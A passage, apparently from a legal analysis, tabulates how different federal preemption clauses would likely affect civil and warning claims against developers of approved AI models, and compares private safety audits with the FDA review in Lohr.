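| Bars different safety requirements of any kind | Uncertain | Probably barred |
| Bars all civil claims over approved models | Barred | Barred |
| Preserves common-law liability | Very likely survives | Probably survives, unless it conflicts with a specific federal decision |
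| Silent | Probably survives | Depends on whether the developer could change the notice itself |

These results assume that the office made a binding decision about the model and its notice. If a private auditor had only confirmed that the developer followed its own safety framework, the warning claim would be much stronger, even under a clause that barred different warnings. The audit would resemble the FDA's limited check of the pacemaker in *Lohr*, because the auditor would not have decided what the chemical company needed to know about the alarms.
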